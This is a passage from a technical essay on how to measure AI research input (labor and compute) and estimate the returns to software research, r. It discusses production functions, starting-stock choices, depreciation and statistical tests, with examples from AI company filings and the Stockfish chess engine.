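Anthropic's filings allow a similar calculation with newer data. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. That is 3.9-fold growth, a rate of 1.36. Combining it with 2.7-fold yearly growth in staff and a compute share of 0.67 gives a growth rate of 1.24 for the index. Because revenue grew almost 14-fold over the same period, much of the new compute probably went to serving customers, and research compute probably grew more slowly than the total.

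Compute's share of Anthropic's research spending is hard to determine. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, which leaves $5.3 billion for everything else. If the $4.1 billion reportedly spent on training covers all of Anthropic's research compute, compute's share must have been at least 0.43, because research pay cannot have exceeded $5.3 billion. With the same growth rates, any share from 0.43 to 1 gives an index between 1.15 and 1.36.

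### Cobb-Douglas and CES

A cost-share index measures past growth. Predicting what happens when only labor or only compute grows requires a production function, a formula for how much research input each combination of the two produces.

The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

I = K^a × L^(1−a)

A Cobb-Douglas production function combines research compute K and labor L into research input K^a × L^(1−a), where a is compute's elasticity. If a is 0.67, doubling compute alone raises research input by 59 percent, while doubling labor alone raises it by 26 percent. A company with this production function always spends the same fraction of its budget on compute. If the price of chips halves while wages stay the same, it uses twice as many chips per researcher. An index that applies one fixed share to every year therefore assumes Cobb-Douglas.

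The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, lets the fraction change:

I = [a × K^rho + (1−a) × L^rho]^(1/rho), where rho = (sigma − 1)/sigma

Here K and L are measured relative to their levels in a starting year. The elasticity of substitution, sigma, is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes one percent more expensive relative to compute. At a sigma of 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and compute's share of a company's budget rises as compute gets cheaper. Below 1, they are complements, and that share falls as compute gets cheaper. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a delivery company needs one driver for each truck.

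The next table shows how much research input rises when labor grows but compute does not. Each input starts with half of the spending.

| Sigma | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | ×4.6 | ×330 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | ×3.2 | ×32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | ×2.8 | ×10 | ×32 |
| 0 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 |

A sigma of 0.83 corresponds to a rho of −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the bottleneck argument with that value and calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

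The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, sigma, matters greatly for forecasts in which AI labor becomes abundant, but less for measuring past research input, because the cost shares observed each year already reflect any substitution. For past years, sigma is mainly useful for estimating how the shares changed when spending data are missing.

### Why one dataset gave two answers

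Whitfill and Wu estimated sigma from the way AI companies responded to changing prices. They fitted this equation to their data on four companies:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + sigma × log(wage / price of compute)

Each company has its own constant. The regression has 27 yearly observations, although the years listed for the four companies add up to only 25.

The estimate of sigma was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. This estimate means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. Under Cobb-Douglas, they would have used only twice as much.

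Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. This adds the logarithm of final-run compute to the right side of the equation, with a coefficient of 1 − sigma. The estimate of sigma fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a sigma of zero would mean researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

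The same behavior can support both conclusions. As a simplified example, suppose that over several years wages stay constant, the price of compute falls by 90%, and a company's final training run and research compute per employee both grow 100-fold.

- With compute as the input, labor has become ten times as expensive relative to compute, and the company uses 100 times as much compute per employee. Sigma is log(100)/log(10), or 2.
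- With near-frontier experiments as the input, each experiment needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number per employee despite the higher price, so sigma is 0.

In both versions, the company spends ten times as much on research compute per employee. This could mean that it is eager to buy something that became cheaper, or that it can't do without something that became more expensive. Spending data alone can't settle which explanation is right, because the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be to provide useful information about a frontier model.

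The imputed data make the second estimate especially weak. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one-third of final-run compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in their data. Final-run compute is also on both sides of the second equation, as a control and, divided by three, as research compute. Controlling for it leaves only variation in headcount to explain. The estimate near zero therefore shows that headcount hardly varied with relative prices once final-run compute was held fixed, and cannot show how companies trade researchers against experiments. The second regression's near-perfect fit (R² of 0.98) has the same cause.

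This also undermines an argument for preferring the second version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the compute version were correct, adding final-run compute as a control should not change sigma. But the control is their measure of research compute multiplied by three, so the estimate of sigma could have collapsed even if the compute version were correct.

The first estimate also depends on the imputation. Consider a period in which wages rose tenfold relative to compute prices. If research compute per employee grew by a factor ten times larger than imputed, the true sigma would be 1 higher than estimated, and if the factor were ten times smaller, it would be 1 lower.

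Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | Sigma for compute | Sigma for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23 observations) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
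| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases. However, calculating compute prices differently moves the first estimate below 1, making compute and labor mild complements. With a standard error of 0.10, that result is also compatible with Cobb-Douglas. The price series involves guesswork, since Whitfill and Wu had to assume which chips each company was using and took the rental rate of its cloud provider.

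Substitution is also hard to estimate because wages rose relative to compute prices throughout the period, while companies were learning that larger models work better. That gave them a reason to buy more compute whatever the price, which is easy to confuse with substitution in a regression on so few companies. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Cobb-Douglas is therefore a reasonable default for a historical index, but only because the evidence doesn't clearly favor an elasticity of substitution above or below one.

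### Elasticities from individual research groups

Another method compares research groups with different resources instead of using budgets. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimates how much a group's progress depended on its compute and on the ability of its researchers. It uses data from 136 published computer vision experiments, 96 on image classification and 40 on object detection.

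They measured progress as the improvement over the models other researchers were using as a baseline at the time. The measure is the log of the ratio of new to baseline accuracy, plus the log of the ratio of baseline to new error rate. If the baseline is 75 percent accurate and the new model is 80 percent accurate, progress is log(80/75) + log(25/20), or 0.29.

The study measured authors' ability with a neural network trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network used information about each paper's authors, such as their past publications, to predict the paper's later citations and the rank of its journal or conference. One layer compressed this information into a single number, which served as the measure of the authors' human capital. On papers not used in training, this number explained more than 55 percent of the variation in citations and venue rank, four or five times as much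 as common measures such as past citations.

| Experiments | Elasticity for compute | Elasticity for human capital | Compute's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.29–0.31 |
| Object detection | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Both together | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 0.34–0.37 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and is comparable to a cost share. It gives compute about half the weight that Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's budget. With a weight of 0.35, the index for OpenAI falls from 1.15 to 1.01.

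The sum of the two elasticities is between 0.42 and 0.47 for both tasks together. Doubling both a group's compute and its human capital would therefore speed up its progress by only 34 to 39 percent, which corresponds to a lambda below 0.5.

There are good reasons not to apply these weights to frontier companies. Human capital has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. Squaring the network's measure of human capital would keep every team in the same order, but it would halve the elasticity for human capital and raise compute's weight from about 0.35 to 0.5. The compute figures cover the published model but not the failed experiments before it. Accuracy also improves when a group trains the same design with more compute, so part of the compute elasticity reflects larger models rather than better software.

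The comparison with other sciences is more robust, because even the lowest weight in the table is several times the share of US academic science and engineering research spending that goes to equipment and software, which is about 6 percent. Besiroglu and colleagues tested the Cobb-Douglas form and report that their estimates of the elasticity of substitution support it.

### When spending does not reveal value

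The cost-share method assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price, but AI companies often cannot. If a chip shortage limits what a company can buy, another chip may be worth far more to it than the price, so compute's share of spending understates its elasticity. Hoarding chips has the opposite effect, because a company that reserves them years ahead, or to keep them from competitors, pays for some compute that adds nothing to current research.

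Fast growth causes similar errors for labor. A company may want to triple its research staff but can train only half the newcomers this would require, so another experienced researcher would be worth much more than her pay. Hiring may also force the company to raise pay for existing staff, so that one more researcher costs it more than her own salary.

The table applies these problems to the OpenAI example while leaving the growth rates unchanged.

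| Situation | Correct weight for compute | g_I |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reflects value | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Another chip is worth twice its price | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| A quarter of research chips sit unused | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| Another researcher is worth twice her pay | 0.50 | 1.08 |

High chip prices alone don't invalidate the method. Whitfill and Wu note that Nvidia's dominance makes the chip market uncompetitive, but a company that must accept Nvidia's price still has a reason to buy chips until the last one is worth what it costs. This reasoning fails if the company can't buy more chips at that price, or if the price depends on how many it buys.

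Cunningham and colleagues reply that cost shares remain informative even when companies do not minimize costs, because spending reflects what a company believes each input contributes. That is a good answer to the objection that companies make mistakes, since their managers probably know more about the value of compute than outsiders do. It is less convincing when chips are in short supply, because a company may know what chips are worth but be unable to buy as many as it wants, so its spending does not reflect their value.

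A better defense for recent years is that the index is insensitive to the weights, since all the values in the table lie between 1.08 and 1.21. The weights would matter if compute and staff grew at very different rates. If compute grew tenfold in a year while staff grew by 50%, research input would grow 3.9-fold with a compute weight of 0.5 and 6.8-fold with a weight of 0.8.

### Experiments and surveys

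Randomized experiments could measure the elasticities without relying on budgets. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and observing how much software progress they make. Random assignment would keep the best researchers from systematically receiving the most compute, as they may in ordinary company data. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labor as well, giving some teams more people, some more compute and some both.

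Such experiments would be expensive, since a company would have to give some of its teams less than it thinks they should have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of people, so that a company could run the same project many times with different numbers of agents and different compute budgets. The results would show how compute combines with AI labor, which is what matters for automated research, but they might not apply to human teams.

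A small experiment also can't establish whether research on larger models needs larger tests, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ. Ho and Whitfill suggest separately testing how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones. They concede that few organizations have enough compute for the frontier training run needed to test this at the frontier.

Surveys would be much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If their answers describe the pace of progress, the third answer gives lambda. Comparing the first two gives the weights. Sigma depends on whether the combined gain is larger or smaller than the product of the separate gains. The table shows three possible sets of answers and the CES parameters that fit them.

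| Pace with twice the researchers | Pace with twice the compute | Pace with twice both | Compute's weight | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1.15 | ×1.30 | ×1.70 | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| ×1.20 | ×1.42 | ×1.70 | 0.66 | 1 |
| ×1.25 | ×1.45 | ×1.70 | 0.64 | 4 |

Lambda is 0.77 in all three cases. Managers' answers could reveal a compute shortage that spending data would miss, because a manager who can't get enough chips can still say what more of them would achieve. Compute's weight hardly changes across the table, so even rough answers could improve the index. Sigma changes tenfold, from strong complements to strong substitutes, although the first two answers differ by no more than 15 percentage points. Few managers could estimate a hypothetical gain that precisely, so randomized experiments are needed most for estimating sigma.

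## Adding up input over time and choosing a starting value

An index of labor and compute measures how much research a company does in one year. But software efficiency in that year also depends on earlier research, because developers keep the methods they already have. Some analysts therefore measure research input as a stock, the total of all research up to a given date. Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that doubling a research workforce overnight doesn't immediately double the level of technology. In a stock, 200 people add twice as much in a year as 100 people do.

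### The integrated law of motion

The stock follows from the Jones law of motion, in which efficiency grows at the rate theta × A^(−beta) × I^lambda. Erdil and colleagues first move everything that contains A to the left side:

A^(beta − 1) dA = theta × I^lambda dt

Integrating from a starting date, 0, to a later date, t, gives:

A(t)^beta − A(0)^beta = beta × theta × (integral of I^lambda from 0 to t)

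A^beta therefore rises in proportion to accumulated I^lambda. If lambda is 1, the integral is simply all the research since the starting date. Let S0 stand for A(0)^beta / (beta × theta), and let S be S0 plus all later research. The law then becomes:

A = constant × S^(1/beta) = constant × S^r

If lambda is 1, each doubling of the input stock brings r doublings of software efficiency. Otherwise, the analyst has to raise input to the power lambda before adding it up, and r is lambda times the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of the stock.

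The starting stock, S0, is the amount of research that would have produced the starting efficiency if the same law, with the same theta and beta, had always applied. It may differ from the amount of research people actually did before the starting date.

### When stock and flow grow at different rates

If research input has always doubled every year and this year's input is 100, the inputs in earlier years were 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, which add up to 100. The stock then doubles every year too, so r is the same whether the analyst uses the stock or the yearly input.

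The stock and yearly input grow at different rates when input growth changes. Suppose input doubles every year until it reaches 800 and then stays there. The stock rises from 1,600 to 2,400 the next year and 3,200 the year after, growing by 50 percent and then 33 percent. With an r of 1.58, efficiency still rises 1.9-fold and then 1.6-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of yearly input would be impossible, because input growth is zero.

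The stock also adjusts slowly when input growth speeds up. If the stock starts at 1,000 and annual input starts at 100 and doubles each year, the stock grows by 10 percent in the first year, 47 percent in the fourth and 93 percent in the eighth. In a field whose input grows by only 9 percent a year, a similar adjustment takes decades.

### The starting-value problem

Records of research usually begin long after the research did, so an analyst has to choose a starting stock. Suppose research input is 100, 200, 400 and 800 in four successive years, a total of 1,500. Suppose also that software efficiency rises 81-fold, or 6.34 doublings, over the same period and that lambda is 1.

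| Starting stock | Final stock | Doublings of the stock | r | Implied efficiency growth, first year | Implied efficiency growth, fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,510 | 7.24 | 0.9 | ×8.2 | ×1.9 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 4.00 | 1.6 | ×3.0 | ×3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 1.32 | 4.8 | ×1.6 | ×6.4 |

The same data can put r below 1 or far above it, depending on the starting stock. When the starting stock is large, 1,500 units of new research increase it by a small proportion, so each doubling of the stock must have raised efficiency by more. Past doubling implies the middle starting value, 100. Yearly efficiency data could distinguish the three cases, but many studies report only an average growth rate for the whole period.

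A low lambda makes the problem worse because it narrows the gap between early and recent inputs, giving the early ones more weight. With a lambda of 0.5, r is 0.6 if the starting stock is a tenth of the value implied by steady growth, and 8.4 if it is ten times that value. Erdil and colleagues prove that r approaches the simple ratio of growth rates as lambda becomes very large, if input keeps rising. For the chess engine Stockfish, they fitted a lambda of only 0.39, which helps explain why the simple ratio was so far off.

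### Ways to set the starting stock

The most common remedy is the steady-growth formula:

S0 = I0 / (g + d)

I0 is the first year's input, g is its growth rate, and d is the fraction of its value that old research loses each year. The formula gives the starting stock that would already be growing at the same rate as input. With yearly totals, g has to be ordinary percentage growth, so if input doubles each year, g is 1.00. The stock in the example is then 100 if d is zero. Using the logarithmic rate of 0.69 by mistake would give a stock of 144 and raise r from 1.6 to 1.8.

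The formula assumes that input grew at the same rate before the records began as it did afterward. When input grows quickly, the formula gives a small starting stock. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses experiment compute as the input in the law of motion. If that compute grew 3.1-fold a year, as OpenAI's R&D compute may have in 2025, the starting stock would be less than half of the first year's input.

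Even a small starting stock can affect r when the series is short. Suppose research input and efficiency both triple every year for three years. With a starting stock of half a year's worth of first-year input, r is 1. If input had grown by only 50 percent a year up to the first year of the series, the correct starting stock would be two years' worth of first-year input, and r would be 1.6.

Another remedy is to start the series earlier. In the four-year example, records for the four previous years would account for almost 94 of the 100 units in the starting stock. Erdil and colleagues suggest going back to a date when A^beta was far below its later values. They warn that few fields have followed the law with the same parameters indefinitely, and that it is hard to tell how far back to go without knowing beta.

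An analyst can also guess the starting stock but drop the early years when estimating r. Suppose input in the example doubles for four more years while efficiency continues to triple. Estimated from only the last four years, r is 1.55 with a starting stock of 10 and 1.86 with a starting stock of 1,000. That range is much narrower than 0.9 to 4.8, but this method discards half of the data, and it works this well only because input grew so fast.

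The last option is to treat S0 as unknown. If an analyst assumes a value for lambda and knows efficiency at three dates, an equation from Erdil and colleagues removes S0 entirely. With lambda set at 1, it is:

(A2^beta − 1) / (A1^beta − 1) = R2 / R1

A1 and A2 are efficiency at the second and third dates, relative to the first. R1 and R2 are total research from the first date to each of those dates. In the example, efficiency is 9 after two years and 81 after four, while total research is 300 after two years and 1,500 after four. Beta is then 0.63, which gives an r of 1.58 and a starting stock of 100.

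This method depends heavily on the middle measurement. If efficiency had risen 5-fold after two years, r would be 2.7; if 27-fold, 0.7. Estimates of AI efficiency growth often differ by more than that, so an analyst without reliable yearly data should report a range for S0 and the matching range for r.

### Research from before deep learning

Old research belongs in the starting stock if it contributed to the starting level of efficiency. In a series that begins in 2018, developers already have the Transformer, so the research that led to it is part of the stock. In a series that begins in 2012, that research belongs in the yearly input, because the measured gains include the switch to the Transformer. Decades of work on hand-written grammar rules contributed little to today's language models, so including all of it would make both S0 and r too high.

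The choice of which earlier research to count can affect the result even over a long period of fast growth. The number of deep learning authors in computer vision grew by about 89 percent a year, so the steady-growth formula gives a starting stock equal to 1.1 years of research at the 2012 level. If earlier vision research also counts and amounts to ten years at that level, r rises from 1.45 to 2.2.

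A new approach can also make progress easier again, which a law with a single beta can't represent. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. After such a change, the stock that best fits later progress may be much smaller than the amount of research done before the change. For language models, r is therefore worth calculating both with and without research from before the Transformer.

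### Does research lose its value?

Studies of business research usually let the stock depreciate:

next year's stock = (1 − d) × this year's stock + this year's input

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, applied this method to US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. They tried values of d from 10 to 30 percent a year and describe 15 percent as the common choice. They call the loss obsolescence because a company's research loses commercial value when rivals introduce better products, even though the knowledge itself doesn't wear out.

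The choice of d strongly affects the estimated financial return on research. For 2008 to 2018, Ando and colleagues found a return of 23.5 percent with a d of 15 percent, and 48.3 percent with a d of 30 percent. But they note that other studies have found that d has little effect on the elasticity of output with respect to research. When growth is steady, d also has little effect on r, because the stock and yearly input grow at the same rate whatever d is.

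When growth is uneven, depreciation changes r too. Suppose input doubles every year until it reaches 800, then stays there for four years while efficiency rises 8-fold. For those four years, r is 1.9 without depreciation, 2.2 if d is 10 percent, 2.4 if it is 15 percent and 3.3 if it is 30 percent. A higher d raises r because more of each year's research replaces what the stock has lost, so the stock grows less for the same rise in efficiency.

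Business depreciation rates are a poor guide for software efficiency. When the Transformer replaced the LSTM, research on the LSTM lost much of its commercial value, but nobody's software became less efficient. With a positive d, efficiency would fall if all research stopped, even though developers would still have the code and papers. Zero is therefore the best default for the field as a whole. A small positive value could make sense for a single secretive company, which may lose unwritten knowledge when staff leave, or for code tuned to chips that are no longer in use.

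### How Davidson and his co-authors accumulate research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. It supports this definition partly with experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That evidence is indirect, because experience curves are based on cumulative production, not cumulative research.

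Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) used cumulative spending to measure research input for hardware. According to Forethought, he estimated that the cost of computing power had historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be somewhat too high. Erdil and colleagues cite the report as an example of dividing growth rates. That method needs no explicit starting stock, but it gives the same r as assuming the stock starts at its steady-growth value.

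A model can also include an unstated starting stock. In Eth and Davidson's simplest illustration, AI systems write papers, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If each further doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, progress is exponential and r is 1. The total number of papers written is then 2, 6 and 14 after successive doublings. These totals do not double each time, but the stock does if the field starts with two papers, because it then grows from 2 to 4, 8 and 16.

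Eth and Davidson take their main estimate of r for AI software, 1.4, from the computer vision analysis by Erdil and colleagues. The starting stock in that analysis depends on the fitted values of theta and beta. The initial range for the stock is centered near its steady-growth value but allows values about 13 times higher or lower. Erdil and colleagues warn that the choice of range matters a lot when there is only one observation. If efficiency grows much more slowly than the initial assumptions imply, the fitted r tends to be low, which accounts for part of the shortfall.

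Davidson and Houlden also define r in terms of cumulative input, but they describe the same estimate as 1.4 doublings of efficiency for every doubling of the researcher population, which is a flow. The two descriptions are equivalent only if the population had been growing steadily for a long time.

### Checking a published estimate

A reader can test how much a published r depends on the starting stock. With lambda at 1 and no depreciation:

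r = log(efficiency gain) / log(1 + T/S0)

T is total research during the period. The test takes three steps:

1. Calculate S0 from the first year's input and its growth rate, using the steady-growth formula.
2. Add up the input for all the years to get T.
3. Calculate r with that S0, with a third of it and with three times as much.

The table applies the test to the four software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied and to two rougher estimates. One is Forethought's estimate for algorithms in general, which compares a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. The other is the case in which research input and efficiency at AI companies both triple every year for three years.

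| Estimate | Growth of yearly input over the period | S0, in years of first-year input | r with a third of S0 | r with S0 | r with three times S0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | ×590 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| AI companies, three years | ×27 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Algorithms in general, 1970–2014 | ×20 | 14 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | ×6 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
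| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | ×6 | 12 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | ×4 | 13 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The estimate for computer vision is the least sensitive to the starting stock, because yearly input grew so much that this stock became a tiny part of the total. Input to reinforcement learning also grew fast, but over only four years. For AI companies and linear programming, a threefold error in the starting stock is enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

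## Testing whether an input measure explains progress

Dividing one growth rate by another gives a value for r even if the input series has nothing to do with progress. Erdil and colleagues therefore propose that, before relying on an input series, an analyst should at least show that a model using it predicts progress better than a model in which research input has no effect.

### The lambda = 0 test

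Setting lambda to 0 removes research input from the Jones law of motion, because I^0 is 1 whatever I is. Progress can still slow as software improves, but more research can't speed it up. The test has three steps:

1. Fit the law to the efficiency data with lambda fixed at 0, and calculate how likely the fitted model makes those data.
2. Fit the law again with lambda free to take any value, using the input series.
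3. Compare the two. An extra parameter always improves the fit a little, so calculate a p-value, the probability of an improvement at least this large if input really had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 passes.

Ideally, an analyst would try several input series and keep the one that fits best, but Erdil and colleagues consider this too optimistic because often none of the series beats the model without input. Trying many series also makes a false success more likely. With ten irrelevant and unrelated series, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent.

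### A failure: research and productivity in the United States

Erdil and colleagues applied the test with total factor productivity as the output. Their input series came from Bloom and his co-authors, who divided US research spending by graduates' earnings. The yearly values from 1948 to 2014 give 66 yearly changes.

The best fit had a lambda of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and a beta of 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51. Letting lambda vary made the data only about three times as likely as fixing it at 0, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.13. As a second check, the model was refitted to 100 resampled versions of the data. Lambda was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. This suggests a p-value of about 0.06, which also narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

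Sixty-six observations would normally be plenty, but research input and productivity rose together so closely that their correlation was 0.974. When two explanatory series have a correlation of rho, the effective sample size for separating their effects is roughly:

effective sample size = number of observations × (1 − rho²)

A correlation of 0.974 leaves only about as much independent information as 3 of the 66 observations would provide if the variables were uncorrelated. The data therefore can't show whether productivity growth held steady because research mattered a lot and ideas became much harder to find, or because neither effect was large.

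The ratio of lambda to beta, r, is easier to estimate. Among the resamples with a positive lambda, r had a median of 0.251 and a standard error of 0.056. The data therefore give a fairly precise r if we assume that this research drove productivity, but they give little support for that assumption.

Forecasts often need lambda itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also notes that lambda is hard to separate from beta for the whole economy, and uses 0.75 for lambda and 2.4 for beta. Those values imply an r of 0.31, not far from 0.25. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, progress would at first speed up 5.6-fold with a lambda of 0.75 and 21-fold with a lambda of 1.33.

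An input measure can fail the test even if research is useful, since the problem may lie in the output series. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that US productivity fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Productivity also depends on recessions and on how well an economy uses its resources, which can hide the effect of research.

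An input measure may also fail to explain progress because of timing. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and his co-authors compare each year's productivity growth with the number of researchers in the same year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that can raise productivity for many years. If most of the benefit arrives ten years later, a test that compares research with progress in the same year could fail even with a perfect count of researchers.

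### Why smooth growth is weak evidence

Any two quantities that grow at steady rates are perfectly correlated in logarithms, so a high correlation between research input and efficiency does not show that one drives the other. In the next table, software efficiency triples every year, and four versions of the law of motion fit this growth exactly.

| Input series | Yearly growth of input | Lambda | Beta | Predicted yearly growth of efficiency | r |
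|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | ×3 | undefined |
| Research staff | ×2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | ×3 | 1.58 |
| Research staff | ×2 | 1 | 0.63 | ×3 | 1.58 |
| Cinema ticket prices | ×1.05 | 1 | 0.04 | ×3 | 22.5 |

Choosing between these versions would require data from a period when staff numbers grew unusually fast or slowly, not just more years of the same growth. If efficiency growth also changed in that period, the versions that include staff numbers would fit better than the others.

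### When the conclusion depends on the series

If the data can't identify the right input series, the result depends on which one the analyst chooses. Guzey and colleagues illustrate this by taking Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold and reducing it in four steps. The last column of the table gives the r that each version implies if density doubled every two years.

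| Adjustment, added to those above it | Growth of research input, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| None (all research at key firms) | ×18 | 5.2 |
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | ×8 | 7.2 |
| Leave out work on sensors, solar cells and other uses | ×4 | 10.8 |
| Allow for less talented researchers | ×1 | undefined |
| Allow for older, slower companies | ×0.5 | negative |

The first adjustment is the best supported, because Bloom and his co-authors made it themselves as an alternative estimate. The other three are assumptions. For the second, Guzey and colleagues assume that the number of uses for semiconductors doubled. They do have evidence that the original count is too broad, since it includes about 102,000 researchers attributed to Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia in 2014, and these companies design chips but don't manufacture them.

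The talent adjustment assumes that the typical chip researcher fell from the top 0.25 percent of ability to the top 0.75 percent as the best people moved into software. Guzey and colleagues estimate from studies of mathematically gifted children that this would cut ideas per person by a factor of four. The last adjustment, for company age, is the least convincing, because if researchers at an old company achieve less with the same effort, their research productivity has fallen, not their research input.

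Bloom and his co-authors replied in September 2021, in a response that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay. They asked whether anyone really believes that the quality-adjusted number of researchers advancing chip density was the same in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues had already called a constant number implausible and described their calculation as hypothetical. The two sides therefore agree that research input grew, but not on how much. The amount of growth affects r, which doubles between the first and third rows of the table.

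The lambda = 0 test couldn't settle the dispute because Bloom and his co-authors treat progress in chip density as a steady 35 percent a year, which a model without research input fits perfectly.

### A success: the Stockfish chess engine

Stockfish is a free chess program that many people help improve. Contributors use a shared platform called Fishtest to test whether proposed code changes make the program stronger. Erdil and colleagues used the number of completed tests per day as their measure of research input. They calculated efficiency from Stockfish's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, counting a gain of about 99 points as one doubling. This gave them daily data on input and 255 measurements of efficiency.

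| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| Beta | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The p-value was 0.004. Letting lambda vary made the data about 60 times as likely, compared with three times for US productivity.

Erdil and colleagues also tested the model on data it had not been fitted to. They fitted both versions to the first 80 percent of the measurements and compared how well each predicted the rest. The version with input made the later measurements about 16 times as likely as the version without it did, an advantage they call slight. They chose the 80 percent cutoff so that the first part would include the jump in efficiency in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. Without that jump, the comparison would have depended mainly on how well each version allowed for sudden leaps.

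The test worked because the number of Fishtest runs rose and fell instead of growing smoothly. With a lambda of 0.392, doubling the number of runs should make progress 31 percent faster, while a model that leaves out research input predicts no difference. Comparing busy and quiet periods therefore provides evidence about lambda, even if the long-run trends do not.

Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and tests by 23 percent. The ratio of these growth rates implies an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The fitted r is below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress under full automation, but only by 1.2 standard errors, so the data don't rule out an r above 1.

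This r measures input by the number of tests, not the number of developers. Each completed test counts once, however much thought or computing time went into it, and the number of tests can grow because the platform has more computers. If the number of developers doubled and each ran twice as many tests, the number of tests would quadruple, so an r of 0.825 for tests would correspond to 1.65 for developers. Combining the Stockfish estimate directly with growth in a company's staff would therefore be a mistake.

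Even a p-value of 0.004 does not show that more testing caused the faster progress. Contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would have sped up progress even without the extra tests. For example, if promising ideas alone made progress 15 percent faster in the periods with twice as many tests, the true lambda would be 0.19, less than half the estimate. The estimate could also be too low, if contributors test more when progress has stalled.

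To rule this out, an analyst needs an instrument, which is something that changes the amount of research but doesn't otherwise affect progress. A power failure that took testing computers offline for a month would be a good one. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument with enough data but didn't find one.

### Why the test is weak for AI companies

Most estimates of r for AI software have not passed a test like this. The estimates based on author and paper counts each use a single average rate of efficiency growth, and Epoch AI acknowledges that one data point is not enough to test a model's fit. It therefore gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate.

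Yearly company data are hardly better. Headcounts for 2022 to 2025 provide only three yearly changes, which are too few to estimate the three unknowns in the law of motion (theta, lambda and beta) as well as the size of the random fluctuations.

A longer series would still have little power if growth were smooth. Erdil and colleagues suggest a linear regression as a simple way to fit the law:

log(growth rate of A) = log theta − beta × log A + lambda × log I

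The standard error of lambda is then approximately the noise in the left side, divided by the spread of log I and by the square root of the effective sample size. The next table gives the smallest estimate of lambda that would have a p-value below 0.05, assuming that research input triples every year and that estimates of efficiency growth are typically off by 30 percent.

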